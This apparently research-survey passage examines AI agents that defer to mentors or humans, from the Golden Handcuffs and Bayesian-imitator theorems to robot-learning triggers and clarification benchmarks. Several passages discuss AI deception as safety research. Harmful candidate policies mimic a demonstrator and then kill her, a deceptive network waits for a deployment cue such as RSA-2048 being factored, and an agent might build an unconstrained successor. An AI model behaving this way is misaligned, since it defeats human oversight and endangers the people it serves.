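Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds on both the total regret and the share of steps with a query shrink as

T^(−1/(2n+2))

In a run of a million steps, this factor is about 0.03 if one number describes each state, 0.1 if two do and 0.53 if ten do. With ten numbers, it falls to 0.1 only in a run of 10²² steps. The agent needs a precedent close to every state it meets, and the number of small neighbourhoods needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the dimension. The paper suggests that recorded demonstrations could supply many of these precedents in advance. It also acknowledges that the agent has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to having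 a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, consider the same unrestricted environments as the pessimistic agent, but their agent uses an ordinary average instead of the worst case. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designers. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects little gain from a novel scheme and sees a risk of receiving −L.

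The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected value under its mixture of world-models. The value is a discounted average of future rewards, with nearer rewards counting for more. If the best available value is −1 or below, the agent yields to a mentor for one step. Suppose the agent gives probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on. Its value is then at most

1 − (L + 1)p

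so it yields whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent disaster is enough.

An agent that yielded control to a mentor only when its expected value was low might never discover that a mentor knows a better strategy. So at step t, the agent also starts exploring with probability t^(−1/3), handing control to a randomly chosen mentor for several steps. This probability falls from 0.1 at step 1,000 to 0.01 at step one million.

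The mentor periods lengthen in proportion to the logarithm of the time step t, and they are longer for agents that look further ahead. If each step's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, a mentor period that starts at step one million lasts about 230 steps. The agent acts for about 100 steps between periods at that stage, so mentors are still acting about 70 per cent of the time. By the trillionth step, their share falls to about 4 per cent.

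Ebtekar and Cohen proved a bound on the agent's regret against its best mentor. They count the steps up to T at which the agent's expected future reward is at least ε below its best mentor's. For any ε above zero, the expected count grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so the share of such steps tends to zero. The comparison starts from the agent's own history, which makes it the kind of measure that Plaut and colleagues criticise. An agent already in a trap could satisfy it, so safety requires a separate theorem.

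That theorem uses the same kind of twin as the 2020 proof. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from the history whether E has just happened. The agent's prior covers every computable environment, including programs that copy the real world until E and then pay −L for ever. Adding this twist to a program takes about K bits, so the altered programs keep a share of the weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ for as long as E has never happened. If

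L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E, this share is large enough to pull the value of causing E down to −1. The agent's own choices then never cause E before a mentor does. The 2020 guarantee held only with high probability and became weaker in more complex environments. This one has neither limitation.

The expected number of times the agent yields for safety is also finite, at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w_μ) over an unlimited lifetime, where γ is the discount factor, here 0.99. With L = 1,999 and a prior weight w_μ of one in a million on the true environment, the limit is about 2.8 million steps. It grows with the logarithm of 1/w_μ, whereas the imitator's s grows with the fourth power of 1/w. One reason for the difference is that this agent learns about the world at every step, not only when it asks.

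Greater safety requires a larger L, and the L required doubles with each extra bit in the description of E. If K + C is only 20 bits, less than three characters of text, L has to be about a million. The bound on the sum of squared shortfalls in value includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). Since the sum can't exceed T anyway, the bound is uninformative until T reaches about 3 × 10³⁸. The agent may do much better than the bound guarantees, but Ebtekar and Cohen give no experimental results, and they write that experiments are needed to show whether designers can find an acceptable balance between safety and performance.

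The paper also discusses several other weaknesses. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't be the first to achieve a simply described result that no mentor can achieve. Its safety depends on mentors never causing the bad event themselves, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its constraints, and a mentor who later took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior includes every computable environment.

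### When the predictor is only approximate

A practical version would have to replace the ideal mixture with a trained predictor, and the predictor's errors could change the moments at which the agent yields. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, calculates how accurate the predictor must be to prevent this in runs of fixed length. Let b be a limit on how far the two predictors can differ on the probability of any future event, under any policy that the agent considers. Let ζ be the error from imperfect planning. The ideal and the approximate agent are certain to make the same decision about yielding only if the ideal value is further from the threshold than

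(L + 1)b + ζ

With L = 1,999 and b = 0.001, this margin is at least 2. The ideal value never exceeds 1 and the threshold is −1, so even the best possible value is within the margin, and the approximate agent might yield where the ideal agent would act. Agreement can't be guaranteed on any decision to act unless b is below 2/(L + 1), which is a stricter requirement when L is larger.

If designers raise the threshold by (L + 1)b, the approximate agent will yield whenever the ideal one would. In this example, the threshold moves from −1 to 1, and the agent yields at every step.

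A low average error in training does not ensure that b is small when it matters. Suppose a history occurs in one training run out of 10,000, and the predictor's KL divergence from the ideal mixture is 0.0001 bits per run. All of that error could come after this one history, where the divergence would be 1 bit. Suwandi gives an example in which an error of this size changes the estimated value by 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1, however small the average error is. Dangerous situations are likely to be rare in training data, so this is a serious problem for any agent that has to recognise them. If a history never occurs in training, the bound on the average error does not limit the error after it.

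Yielding at the right moments also does not guarantee safe actions at other times. In another of Suwandi's examples, two worlds are equally likely. Action 0 gives a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and action 1 does the reverse. The ideal agent values both actions equally and takes action 0 by default, while the approximate agent slightly overestimates action 1 and takes that instead. Neither yields, because both expect a reward of about 1/2. In the first world, however, the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate one always fails, even if the prediction error is tiny. Golden Handcuffs would therefore need a further proof about the actions an approximate agent takes between its requests for help.

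### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping a reward-seeking agent close to the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda instead of an ordinary Bayesian one. They describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so the agent must also avoid actions that, for all it knows, the person might never take. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this constraint with their own agent, which maximises expected value at almost all times. The constraint leaves less room to outperform the person, but it still applies after an event has happened once.

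## What must be true of the human, the models and the setting?

Keeping a reward-seeking agent close to the imitator is useful only if the imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say this imitator is the only agent that asks for help and has been proved to meet this condition with high probability. The proof requires that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates and that α is small enough. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call these requirements the main weaknesses of their results. Their guarantees about events also require that neither the world's response nor the demonstrator's behavior depends on who chose each action.

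### When every candidate is slightly wrong

Suppose a driver never crosses a solid white line and turns left at 70 per cent of forks. The imitator has two equally weighted candidate models, and α is 0.01. The first model matches her at forks but crosses the line with probability 0.01 at every opportunity. The second never crosses the line but turns left at half of the forks.

At first the second candidate keeps the imitator from crossing the line, because the lowest probability that either candidate gives to crossing is zero. But the two candidates also disagree at forks, where the imitator asks a fifth of the time, and her answers there favour the first candidate. After about 56 answers, or 280 forks, the second candidate drops out of the top set. The imitator then has one policy left and never asks again. It now has a one in a hundred chance of crossing the line at each opportunity, so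 after 230 opportunities there is a 90 per cent chance that it has crossed.

The safer candidate ends up with less weight because Bayes' rule favours whichever candidate best predicts the demonstrator's answers overall. A small error about a dangerous action lowers a candidate's weight less than a larger error about a harmless one.

Cohen and colleagues do not cover the case where candidates are only approximately correct. They accept that no computational model will match a person exactly, and that realizability is infeasible in many settings. They think it plausible that if the best available approximation rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them too. In the example, this conclusion depends on what "best" means, because the first candidate predicts the demonstrator better but the second is safer.

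Designers can add more candidates, but this lowers the prior weight of each. In the travel-agency simulation, the candidates' probabilities are all multiples of one third, so no candidate matches a demonstrator who picks a vegetarian restaurant 60 per cent of the time. With multiples of one hundredth, some candidate would come within about half a percentage point on every feature. The number of candidates would rise from about half a million to 10²⁴, and α would have to fall accordingly.

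At the extreme, the candidates could include programs large enough to simulate a whole person. Cohen points out in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator, which avoids the puzzle of a computer modeling itself. But Christiano's guess that w is below 2^(−10¹⁴) was about realistic models of a person, so realizability is easiest to believe for the candidate sets where the theorems' bounds are weakest.

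The same problem, called misspecification, arises in other theories of imitation. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that realizability can fail because a robot may be physically unable to make the expert's movements. It can fail even if the expert demonstrates by remotely controlling a robot of the same make and model.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives results for an imitator that can stop partway through a task. The expert is deterministic and may not match any of the imitator's finite set of deterministic candidates. A candidate's error is the probability that it departs from the expert at least once in a run of H steps, taken in the training environment or a new one, whichever gives the higher probability. The paper says its guarantee degrades gracefully as the best candidate's error grows.

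This measure can be large even when single errors are rare. If the best candidate is wrong in one situation in a thousand, and a run contains 500 unrelated situations, the measure is about 39 per cent. In an environment that never restarts, the run has no end, so any fixed error rate eventually brings the measure close to 100 per cent.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that access to the expert somewhat reduces the growth of errors in practice. It also says that results on misspecification are hard to compare because researchers measure error in incompatible ways.

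### An α that is too high looks like success

The convergence theorems require α to be below w, but the designers don't know w. If they set α too high, the imitator may leave out the true policy and ask fewer questions. The designers would also expect fewer questions from an imitator that has learned well, so they can't detect the mistake from the query rate.

Koen Holtman, a commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, worked through an extreme case in which ten billion candidates have equal weight and only one is the demonstrator's policy. Each of the others has its own goal, but all of them act as she would until she is distracted, and then kill her. If α is one in 10,000, the top set holds 10,000 of the tied candidates, so it has a one-in-a-million chance of including the true policy.

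After the attack, the candidates disagree because they pursue different goals, so the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. She is dead, and the imitator records her silence as a choice to do nothing. It gradually discards every candidate that predicts she would do anything else. Holtman remarked that, under the mathematics, her policy had always been to get herself killed. He accepted that an α below one in ten billion would prevent the attack.

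α also has to stay low. According to Cohen, when the true policy is safely in the top set, a harmful candidate that departs from the demonstrator's behaviour only triggers a query, so it might do better to wait in case the operators raise α after their billionth query. Operators who raise α because the imitator has behaved well could therefore be giving such a candidate a chance to cause harm.

One advantage of the method is that designers have to guess only one number, α. Kosoy's delegating agents, by contrast, need bounds on the mentor's behaviour. She suggested that designers who don't know these bounds can make the parameters depend on how far ahead the agent plans, so that the assumptions become true as the horizon grows. The theory then gives a rate at which regret shrinks, but no figure for the regret at any particular horizon. Cohen answered that α requires only a guess about the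 prior weight of the true policy, not about how often the demonstrator falls into each of possibly infinitely many traps.

### Fairness

Theorems 4 and 5, which compare whole histories, also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness. An environment is fair if its response does not depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the current action or any earlier one. A demonstrator is fair if her choices do not depend on who chose the earlier actions. Theorems 1 to 3 need neither condition.

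The first condition fails if clients reply coldly to any email they know a program wrote. The imitator can then write exactly what the demonstrator would have written and still lose the clients. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear what imitation accomplishes in such a world.

Hidden information can also make an environment unfair. In the frozen-lake example, an expert who can see the unsafe patch goes safely around it on either side, while an imitator that can't see it may pick a side at random without asking. The expert goes left only when that is safe, but the imitator may go left when it isn't, so the environment is unfair by the formal definition.

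In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) study this difference between what the expert and the learner can observe, and warn that it can make plain imitation fail catastrophically. Their agent infers which rewards could explain the demonstrations, using a prior on the penalty for exploring in ways the expert did not demonstrate. It then works out the best policy given what it can observe. In their experiments, the agent explored when its observations differed from the expert's, and otherwise learned to behave optimally from the demonstrations.

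The demonstrator may act differently once the imitator does most of her work. Suppose a sales representative writes every email herself. She remembers what each client has agreed to, and she quotes a wrong price in one email in a thousand. Once the imitator writes most of the emails and only occasionally asks her to write one, she loses track of the clients and quotes a wrong price in one email in fifty. The imitator then learns from these later emails. Even if it copies them perfectly, it will quote wrong prices 20 times as often as she did when she wrote every email.

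Realizability can still hold if the human becomes less careful when others do most of the work. The history includes who chose each action, so a candidate policy can represent this change. By Theorem 3, the imitator can therefore converge to her behaviour as a helper. But Theorems 4 and 5 compare the imitator with a world in which she always acts, and her answers as a helper no longer show what she would do in that world.

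Kosoy raised a more literal form of the problem in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A person taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and a harmful candidate might exploit the difference. She also noted that a harmful program could attack through the physical side effects of running it, such as changes in the hardware, without producing a bad output. The theorems don't cover these side effects because they limit only the actions that the imitator outputs. The best protection Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them.

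### Many candidates, one trained network

The theory also requires a finite set of actions, and the bound on queries grows with the cube root of the number of actions. A robot arm with six joints and 100 settings for each has 10¹² possible actions. If α and w stay the same, its bound is about 8,000 times the bound for two actions.

Keeping many candidate models is a larger practical obstacle. Engineers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors. This produces one model, not a weighted list of candidates. In 2021, commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* debated whether the theory could still apply. The "inner alignment" problem in the title is that training may select a model that has goals of its own and behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise.

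Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away. He read the paper as requiring the trained model itself to be a perfect Bayesian, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the Bayesian update represents the training process, which selects among models. Some of those models might have harmful goals, and the algorithm limits the chance that a harmful one takes effect. Shah still thought the paper mostly left out what makes the problem hard in practice.

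Hubinger withdrew his objection and wrote that he had become much more enthusiastic about the research. He now thought that theory and practice differed in the training process. He expected engineers to prefer a more efficient method than weighing every candidate, however much computing power they had. He compared gradient descent to picking the single policy with the highest posterior weight. An imitator with only that policy would never ask the demonstrator, and Hubinger saw no easy way to make gradient descent search for the top several.

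Kosoy expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian reasoning in some sense, and suggested several ways to get a set of models:

- Train networks from different random starting points, or add noise during training, and keep the whole population.
- For each prediction, train a rival network to predict the opposite, and compare how easily the two fit the data.
- Train a network on artificial environments to recognise when it should ask.

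In reply to the first idea, Hubinger said that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that the evidence suggested larger networks would vary even less. If five networks each have a one-in-ten chance of making a certain mistake, the chance that all five make it is one in 100,000 when their errors are independent, but one in ten when they always err together. Vlad Mikulik had the same worry, and thought an ensemble was safer than one model but might not be safe enough. Cohen answered that he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

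Kosoy's second idea is less exposed to this objection because it looks for disagreement deliberately, but it requires extra training for every prediction. Her third idea moves that work to a training phase in which mistakes are harmless. The designers know the true probability q of each outcome in an artificial environment, so they can score the network's prediction p:

reward = 1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (p + ε)/(q + ε)

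The formula takes the largest value over all outcomes, δ and ε are small constants, and asking earns zero. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while one that gives probability 0.01 to an impossible outcome earns −8.9. The network therefore does better to ask unless it is confident that it is not greatly overestimating the probability of any outcome. The minimum rule avoids the same kind of error. Kosoy thought the exact formula was probably not quite right.

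Hubinger doubted that high reward in training would show that the network was safe. A deceptive network could behave well in every test and wait for a sign that it was in the real world. His example was news that someone had factored RSA-2048, a number so large that the testers could not produce its factors. Kosoy answered that the network could not tell tests from reality if the real environment came from the same distribution as the test environments. If the designers ran n tests, each as long as the real deployment, they could reduce the chance of failure to the order of 1/n.

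Hubinger thought no competitive system could remain so ignorant, because any access to internet text would reveal the date. Kosoy replied that Hubinger was therefore rejecting realizability, which here means the assumption that the real environment comes from the distribution used in training. Hubinger agreed that this was the difficulty and seriously questioned whether the assumption was practical.

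Cohen suspected that any predictor as capable as a person must consider many different hypotheses, as scientists do. Hubinger answered that gradient descent could find a network that considers them, even if its own search were not so broad. The competing hypotheses would then be inside one network. To apply the minimum rule to them, the designers would need a way to extract each one's prediction and weight.

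### Matching the demonstrator, not surpassing her

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorems compare the imitator only with the demonstrator. If a travel agent loses one client in a hundred through bad advice, a perfect imitator of her does too. The benefit Cohen and colleagues describe in their travel-agency example is that the imitator frees up some of the agent's time.

Kosoy pointed out in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that her own agents need stronger assumptions because they aim for nearly optimal performance, which the mentor may not achieve. The commenter adamShimi objected that developers will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation if other kinds of AI can become superhuman. Cohen agreed completely. He divided intelligent agency into prediction and planning, and offered his method as a safer way to predict.

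One way to go further is to imitate a person helped by imitators, then imitate that more capable combination, and so on. Kosoy thought a more cautious setting of the algorithm could handle the errors that build up over many rounds, with limited drawbacks. After enough rounds, though, the combination would be too complex for any candidate to simulate exactly, so realizability would fail even if it had held for the original person. She hoped to address this with infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning when no single hypothesis describes the world completely. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought the method probably wouldn't work with imitated humans anyway, because humans themselves have "bad safety properties".

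## How well do trained systems judge when to ask?

Engineers who build robots and software agents rarely have a weighted list of candidate policies. They usually train a network to act, then add a trigger, a rule for handing control to someone else. These systems have none of the lifetime guarantees that Cohen and colleagues proved for the Bayesian imitator, so the evidence for them is mostly experimental. In many of the experiments, the "expert" who answers is another program.

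### Four triggers for imitating robots

DAgger needs the expert's action for every situation the learner reaches. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduced this burden by training a second network to predict when the driving network would steer differently from the expert. Their system, SafeDAgger, drove in a racing simulator using camera images. The expert, a rule-based program with direct access to the other cars' positions, took over whenever the second network predicted a large steering error.

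A driving network trained only on recordings drove poorly by itself, but perfectly when this trigger could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7.11 per cent of the time on empty tracks and 10.81 per cent in traffic. The expert's share fell as the network retrained on the situations that had caused handovers.

A steering error that is harmless on an open road can be fatal beside a wall. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) reasoned that experts keep away from danger, so unfamiliar situations are more likely to be dangerous. They trained five or ten networks on the same data and treated high variance among the networks' actions as a sign of unfamiliarity. The learner could act only if the variance was low and its action was close to the expert's.

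In Menda and colleagues' tests on a simulated pendulum, the limit on variance kept the learner near states that the expert had labelled. The limit on distance from the expert's action also let the learner act in dangerous regions where its action happened to be close to the expert's. With a simulated running robot, the variance limit produced better learners for the same loss in the combined score of learner and expert. The researchers compared scores but did not compare numbers of queries. They also warned that a limit on variance alone lets the learner make errors of any size in familiar states.

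SafeDAgger often handed control back too early and then had to ask again. *LazyDAgger* (2021) addressed this with two thresholds. The robot calls the human when it predicts a large difference between their actions, and it resumes control only when the actual difference falls below a smaller limit. In one experiment, a robot had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. It succeeded in none of ten trials without help, two of ten with SafeDAgger's rule and eight of ten with LazyDAgger's. Control switched between robot and human 53 times with SafeDAgger's rule and 21 times with LazyDAgger's, although the human chose more actions with LazyDAgger's (43 compared with 34). In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not call the human even though its action was far from hers.

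*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines disagreement among networks with an estimate of risk. A separate network learns roughly how likely the robot is to finish the task from its current state. The robot asks for help when its networks disagree or when success looks unlikely, for example when a ring it should thread over a peg is stuck against the side. The designers choose how often the robot should ask, such as on 1 per cent of steps, and the system sets the thresholds for disagreement and risk each at the level that 1 per cent of past states exceeded.

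The table gives results for the ring task in simulation. The counts are averages over successful training episodes.

| Trigger | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning) | – | – | 24 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
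| Human watches and decides | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Disagreement only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Risk only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger (both) | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human less often than SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger, but each interruption lasted much longer. This gave the robot more than twice as many human actions per episode to learn from, which may explain part of ThriftyDAgger's lead. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 runs, compared with 10 for the method in which a human watches the robot and none for behaviour cloning. With help available, it succeeded in all 15 runs and averaged 0.4 interventions per run.

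### Setting the threshold from a target success rate

In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), designers choose a success rate instead of a budget. The system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's next step. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, the model lists four possible steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a probability. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo adjusts for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares them with past cases where the right option is known.

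Suppose the designers have nine such cases and want the robot to shortlist the right option at least 80 per cent of the time. In the nine cases, the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10. With N cases and an allowed failure rate of ε, the cut-off is the probability at this position in the list, rounded up to a whole number:

(N + 1) × (1 − ε)

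Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth probability, 0.35. In a new scene, the robot shortlists every option with a probability of at least 0.35. If the plastic bowl gets 0.70 and the metal bowl 0.20, only the plastic bowl makes the shortlist, and the robot puts it in the microwave. If the bowls get 0.48 and 0.40, both make the shortlist and the robot asks. A target of 90 per cent would lower the cut-off to 0.10, and the robot would ask in both scenes.

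The method works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the nine cases, its right option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a combined ranking. In eight of those places, its probability is at or above the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, since a worse model only lowers the cut-off and makes the robot ask more questions. If the human always picks the right option when she sees it, the robot succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time.

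The 80 per cent success rate is an average over scenes, so a robot could succeed every time in the easiest 60 per cent of scenes and only half the time in the rest. It is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases, and about 7 per cent of sets of nine cases would give a true success rate below 60 per cent. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off, so that the promised rate holds with 99 per cent probability over the choice of cases.

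This guarantee is much weaker than one that covers a lifetime. A robot that succeeds in 95 per cent of independent tasks has a 92 per cent chance of failing at least once in 50 tasks. By contrast, the Bayesian imitator's chance of ever losing the true policy is at most α/w, however long it runs.

### When the robot's own actions change the data

The argument about ranks fails if the robot's actions affect which scenes it sees next. A robot that puts a bowl in the wrong place may then face scenes unlike any of the calibration cases, and the right option may be missing from the shortlist much more than 20 per cent of the time.

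For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues solve this by calibrating on whole tasks. They collect tasks in which every step was correct and score each task by the lowest probability the model gave to a right option. A task with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.4. As long as every shortlist includes the right option, the human's answers keep the robot on the correct path, so it meets the same kind of scenes as in the calibration tasks. If a shortlist leaves out the right option, the task counts as a failure whatever scenes follow.

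Scoring each task by the step where the robot is least confident lowers the cut-off for plausible actions, so more actions pass it and the robot asks for help more often. The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks, so it may not hold for a robot calibrated in one kitchen and used in another. In simulated and real tasks, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

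Calibration is also harder when a robot keeps learning, because every answer changes how it acts. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses calibration only to set a starting threshold. Its method, CRSAIL, measures the distance from each state to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has already labelled. It runs the initial learner, records these distances, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them exceed it. After each episode, the expert labels the states beyond the threshold and the learner retrains.

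If the learner and its data never changed, it would ask at about the chosen rate. Firouzkouhi and colleagues set this rate at 93 or 95 per cent, but the expert labelled only 3 to 37 per cent as many states as under DAgger. As labelled states accumulated, more of the learner's states had close neighbours among them, so it asked less often. They therefore call the coverage promise an idealised reference, not a strict guarantee. When they recalculated the threshold during training, the learner kept asking at about the same rate however much it had learned.

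The comparison covered three simulated tasks, with 25 runs of each method per task. The table shows each method's queries as a percentage of DAgger's total, and how many runs reached at least 95 per cent of the expert's average reward.

| Task | DAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a double pendulum | 100%, 25 runs | 10.0%, 22 runs | 9.8%, 22 runs | 3.4%, 25 runs |
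| Push an object to a target | 100%, 25 runs | 54.2%, 25 runs | 64.5%, 17 runs | 28.3%, 25 runs |
| Hop on one leg | 100%, 25 runs | 86.2%, 25 runs | 27.6%, 22 runs | 36.7%, 24 runs |

CRSAIL had no clear advantage on the hopping task. The expert usually fell after a few hops, so many of the labelled states led to a fall, and being close to a labelled state was not good evidence that the learner was safe.

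CRSAIL also asks only after an episode has ended, so the expert doesn't have to take over in real time. This works well in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but it would not prevent a crash in a real car.

### Predicting when the expert would step in

Disagreement among networks and distance from labelled states are indirect ways to estimate whether the expert would act differently. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a network to predict this directly. Their method, AIM, starts with one or two episodes in which the expert watches and takes over when necessary.

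The network learns to give a score of −1 to the expert's action in each state where the expert has acted, and +1 to the learner's action in the same state if the two differ by more than a set amount. Another training rule passes part of a high score back to earlier states, so that the learner can ask before it makes a mistake. The learner asks when its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores in its own past states. As its actions come closer to the expert's, its scores fall and it asks less often.

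Cai and colleagues tested AIM in a driving simulator with heavy traffic, allowing each method 2,000 steps of the expert's time. They then tested the learners without the expert on new roads. AIM's learner succeeded in 82 per cent of runs, close to the expert's 84 per cent. EnsembleDAgger's succeeded in 60 per cent, ThriftyDAgger's in 58 per cent and behaviour cloning's in 33 per cent. The expert drove for 24 per cent of the training steps with AIM, compared with 55 per cent with EnsembleDAgger and 21 per cent with ThriftyDAgger. Without the rule that passes scores back to earlier states, AIM's success rate fell to 57 per cent.

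In a second test, the learner had to find its way through a grid of rooms with doors. AIM succeeded in 63 per cent of runs after about 400 steps of the expert's time, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 42 per cent after 2,000 steps.

These success rates measure how well the learners drove after training, with no expert available, so they are only indirect evidence that AIM would ask in time if a human were available. The expert was a trained program, and Cai and colleagues ran no trials with people. They also report the best version of the learner from each training run, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use.

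AIM may miss some mistakes because it gets direct labels only in states where the expert has acted. If the learner makes a mistake in another state and AIM's score there is low, the learner does not ask for help, so no label corrects the score. High scores in later states may still propagate back and raise it. The Bayesian imitator has a similar problem after the true policy drops out of its top set.

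The ranking of the methods also varies between papers. On Hoque and colleagues' ring task, ThriftyDAgger outperformed a human who watched and decided when to step in, with 73 successes to 57. In Cai and colleagues' driving test, it did slightly worse than a human in that role, at 58 per cent compared with 61. On Firouzkouhi and colleagues' pushing task, 8 of ThriftyDAgger's 25 runs never reached the expert's level. A trigger's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to its performance on another, particularly when they come from the researchers who designed the trigger.

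### When all the networks make the same mistake

A trigger based on disagreement cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. For example, if no demonstration includes a reversing lorry, five networks may all treat one as if it were driving forward, and the system will not ask the demonstrator.

In one case from Cai and colleagues' driving simulator, the car in front suddenly turned right. The expert would have taken over, but the disagreement among the networks stayed below the threshold, so the system did not ask for help. On a later curve, the disagreement passed the threshold and the system asked for help, although the learner was driving correctly.

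There is limited evidence on how often all the networks agree on a wrong action, because the robotics experiments mainly report success rates. In the ring task, the robot that relied on disagreement alone failed in 2 of 20 runs with a human on call, so shared mistakes caused at most two failures.

The image-labelling experiment by Johnson and colleagues gives a more direct measurement. Their ensemble estimated its own error at about a quarter of the true value or less, and training on pairs of answers corrected this underestimate.

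Other remedies use information besides the networks' agreement. Hoque and colleagues estimate risk based on whether the robot has finished the task from similar states. Adding this estimate to the disagreement trigger raised success with help from 18 of 20 runs to all 20, though the difference could be due to chance. Success without help rose from 49 to 73 of 100 runs, but the robot also received more than five times as many human actions per episode.

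AIM's trigger compares the learner's actions with the expert's and does not depend on agreement among networks. Cai and colleagues separately examined states where the expert braked or turned sharply. Throughout training, AIM's learner departed from the expert in a smaller share of these states than the learners that relied on disagreement among networks. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a different trigger can reduce mistakes in dangerous situations.

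CRSAIL can detect that a state is new even if every network is confident about what to do there. It is less useful in a familiar state that requires great precision, such as the moment when a robot places a ring over a peg.

Conformal calibration can turn confident mistakes into questions if the calibration cases include enough such mistakes. If the model in the nine-case example had given the right option a probability of only 0.02 in two cases, the cut-off would be 0.02 and the robot would ask about almost everything. But a mistake that occurs in one scene in a thousand would barely affect a cut-off based on 400 cases, and a target success rate of 95 per cent would allow it anyway.

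### Do language-model agents ask at the right moments?

An agent built on a language model usually directs its questions to the user who gave it the instruction. Most tests of such agents leave information out of an instruction and check whether the agent asks for it. Asking for missing information is different from asking for approval, which an agent may need even when the instruction is clear. For example, an agent told to empty a folder may need permission before it deletes the only copy of a file.

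Language models often choose one interpretation of an unclear request and answer confidently. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompting alone did not solve this, because the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

They therefore trained a model with two rewards. The first teaches the model when to ask, and depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The second teaches it how to ask, and measures how much the user's reply increases the log-probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the correct answer. If the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the question is so vague that the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the gain is zero. On three question-answering benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the strongest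 alternative from other researchers, which used a larger model.

An agent that asks often does not necessarily judge well when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of unclear instructions. Across clear and unclear instructions together, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95 per cent of the time. An agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on the first measure, but only 50 per cent on the second if half of the instructions were clear. In the *CLEAT* experiment, methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask.

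Benchmarks for longer tasks also penalise unnecessary questions. *LHAW* (2026) marks a question as redundant if the agent has already asked it, and as unnecessary if the task description contains the answer. It also flags agents that ask three or more questions for little improvement in their results. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models differ widely in how they ask for clarification on LHAW's 285 tasks with missing information. The paper also describes HiL-Bench, a benchmark that penalises agents for asking too much and for failing to refer a problem to a human.

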